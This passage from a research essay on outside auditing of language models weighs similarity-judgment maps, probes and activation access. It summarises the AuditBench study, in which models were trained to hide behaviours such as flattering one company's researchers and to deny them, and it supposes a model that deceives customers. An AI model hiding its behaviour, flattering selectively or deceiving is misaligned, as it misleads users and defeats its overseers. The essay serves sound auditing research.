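Answers alone cannot establish this claim, because two networks can give identical answers and still have different hidden distances. The best outside evidence comes from Schiekiera and colleagues, who found an average correlation of 0.43 in eight open models. That is too low for reading individual distances from a map.

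Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that their method applies "in principle" to closed models, since researchers can first check it against the activations of open ones. This assumes that the closed model behaves like the open models they checked, but results varied widely among those. The test covered only common English nouns, so its results are weak evidence about other languages or whole job applications.

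It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, if the closed model resembles the eight open ones, concepts its answers place close together are more likely than average to be close in its hidden states. That might help another researcher decide where to look, but it would not support a claim about any particular pair of concepts.

No audit published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a closed model's hidden structure with similarity judgments. The closest example is the method of Abramski and colleagues, who treat prompted word associations as proxies for a model's internal representations. They ask a model for free associations and link each cue to its responses in a network. They then simulate activation spreading from one word, such as "woman", and measure how much reaches another. Researchers can build the same kind of network from human associations and compare the two directly.

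Whether such a network resembles the model's hidden states is a separate question. Schiekiera and colleagues found only a weak match between free associations and hidden states. They did not simulate spreading activation, so their result doesn't directly test the network method, but it does show that calling the network a proxy for hidden states requires evidence.

### The model has or lacks a feature

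A model computes its answers from its hidden states, so the answers cannot carry more information about a property than the hidden states do. If a model reliably ranks objects by size when asked, its hidden states must contain information about size while it answers. This shows that the model represents size in the most permissive sense of the word, without assuming anything about hidden distances. A claim that a feature is present is therefore easier to support than a claim about geometry.

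The auditor still has to rule out that the model is judging by a related property. Large objects are often heavy, so a model that judged by weight would answer many size questions correctly. Questions that separate the two, such as whether a beach ball is larger than a cannonball, would help. Even then, the answers would not show that the model stores size along one direction or uses it in any other task.

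Showing that a network does not represent a feature is much harder than showing that it does, because the judgments cannot reveal a direction that none of the tested questions draws on. An auditor who found no sign of gender in a map of occupations could conclude only that gender had little effect on the answers to the questions asked.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) offers evidence that this is a practical problem. Its researchers altered a model's activations along a direction associated with a chosen concept and measured the effect on its predictions. They often found substantial bias where a standard text-only test had shown little. A different text-only test then confirmed the risk, so the bias did affect the outputs, but the standard test had not used the inputs that would reveal it.

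### The model has a hidden aim

An auditor would have to know how a hidden aim changes similarity judgments to infer it from triplets, and nobody has shown this for any aim. Similarity judgments describe which concepts a model treats as alike, but an aim affects what the model does, so a model could place "profit" and "honesty" in ordinary positions and still deceive customers to make a sale. Unusual positions could also have a harmless cause, such as specialised training text.

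In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well other methods find hidden behaviours. They trained each of 56 models to show one of 14 behaviours and not to admit to it. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. A model could learn to do this without judging any two concepts to be more alike than before.

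A second AI model investigated each of the 56 target models and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22%. None of the 13 sets of tools included similarity judgments.

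Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could test triplets by putting the same 300-concept questions to each altered model and to the original. They would also need models trained on harmless material, because any further training might change some answers. The test would support the use of triplets only if investigators who did not know the planted behaviours could identify them from the changes in answers.

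### What access to activations adds

An auditor with access to the activations can extract 300 hidden states at a layer, calculate the 44,850 distances between them, and derive all 13.4 million triplets from those distances without asking any questions. For most purposes, though, the distances make the triplets redundant.

The auditor can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the hidden states. A probe can find information that the model does not use in its similarity answers. If the probe finds gender in the hidden states for occupations, the auditor can alter that information and check whether the model's decisions about applications change. Neither a map nor a probe can show whether the model uses the information.

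Access to a model's internals also helps establish where the model came from. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own, and the open model Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. This shows that they answer similarly, but not that one derives from the other. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method called REEF that tests for derivation by comparing two models' activations on the same inputs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes a large performance gap between identification methods with internal access and those without it.

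For Kaplan's reasoning model, readings of the activations moved steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, while its answers hardly changed until that share reached 90%. But he took the readings with the model's reasoning switched off, and in that setting the answers shifted steadily too. A text-only auditor who could switch off the reasoning would have found the same problem, so the result is not strong evidence that auditors need internal access.

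Internal access does not guarantee a better audit either. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that read or altered activations did worse overall than the best text-only tools. The activation tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% for one group of models and lowered it for others. The investigating model often failed to turn a relevant internal signal into the right hypothesis. Some of the successful text-only tools require control over how a reply begins or how the prompt is formatted, which the developer of a closed model may not allow.

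### Whether a text-only audit is worth doing

Similarity questions are cheap. Parikh's audit of OpenRouter used 36,918 short questions and cost $7.20, or about 0.02 cents each. At that price, the 600 questions about 300 concepts would cost 12 cents per version, and the 17,000 for a map would cost about $3.30. The most capable closed models cost more, especially if they reason before answering, but cost would rarely be an obstacle.

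Researchers can also put the questions to any model that can follow instructions, so they can compare models without first deciding which layers correspond. An outside auditor can repeat the test after each update without the developer's cooperation.

Most of the practical questions, however, have more direct tests. Random prompts detect updates more cheaply, one-word answers identify models, and paired applications measure bias in screening. The distances on a map also look exact, and a reader can easily mistake them for distances inside the network. An auditor who publishes a map should label it with the wording, settings and date, and describe it as a map of the model's answers.

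Triplets are probably most useful in an audit for exploration. If a map of 300 concepts placed "career break" unexpectedly close to "unreliable", the auditor could submit matched applications with and without a career break and see whether the model scored them differently.
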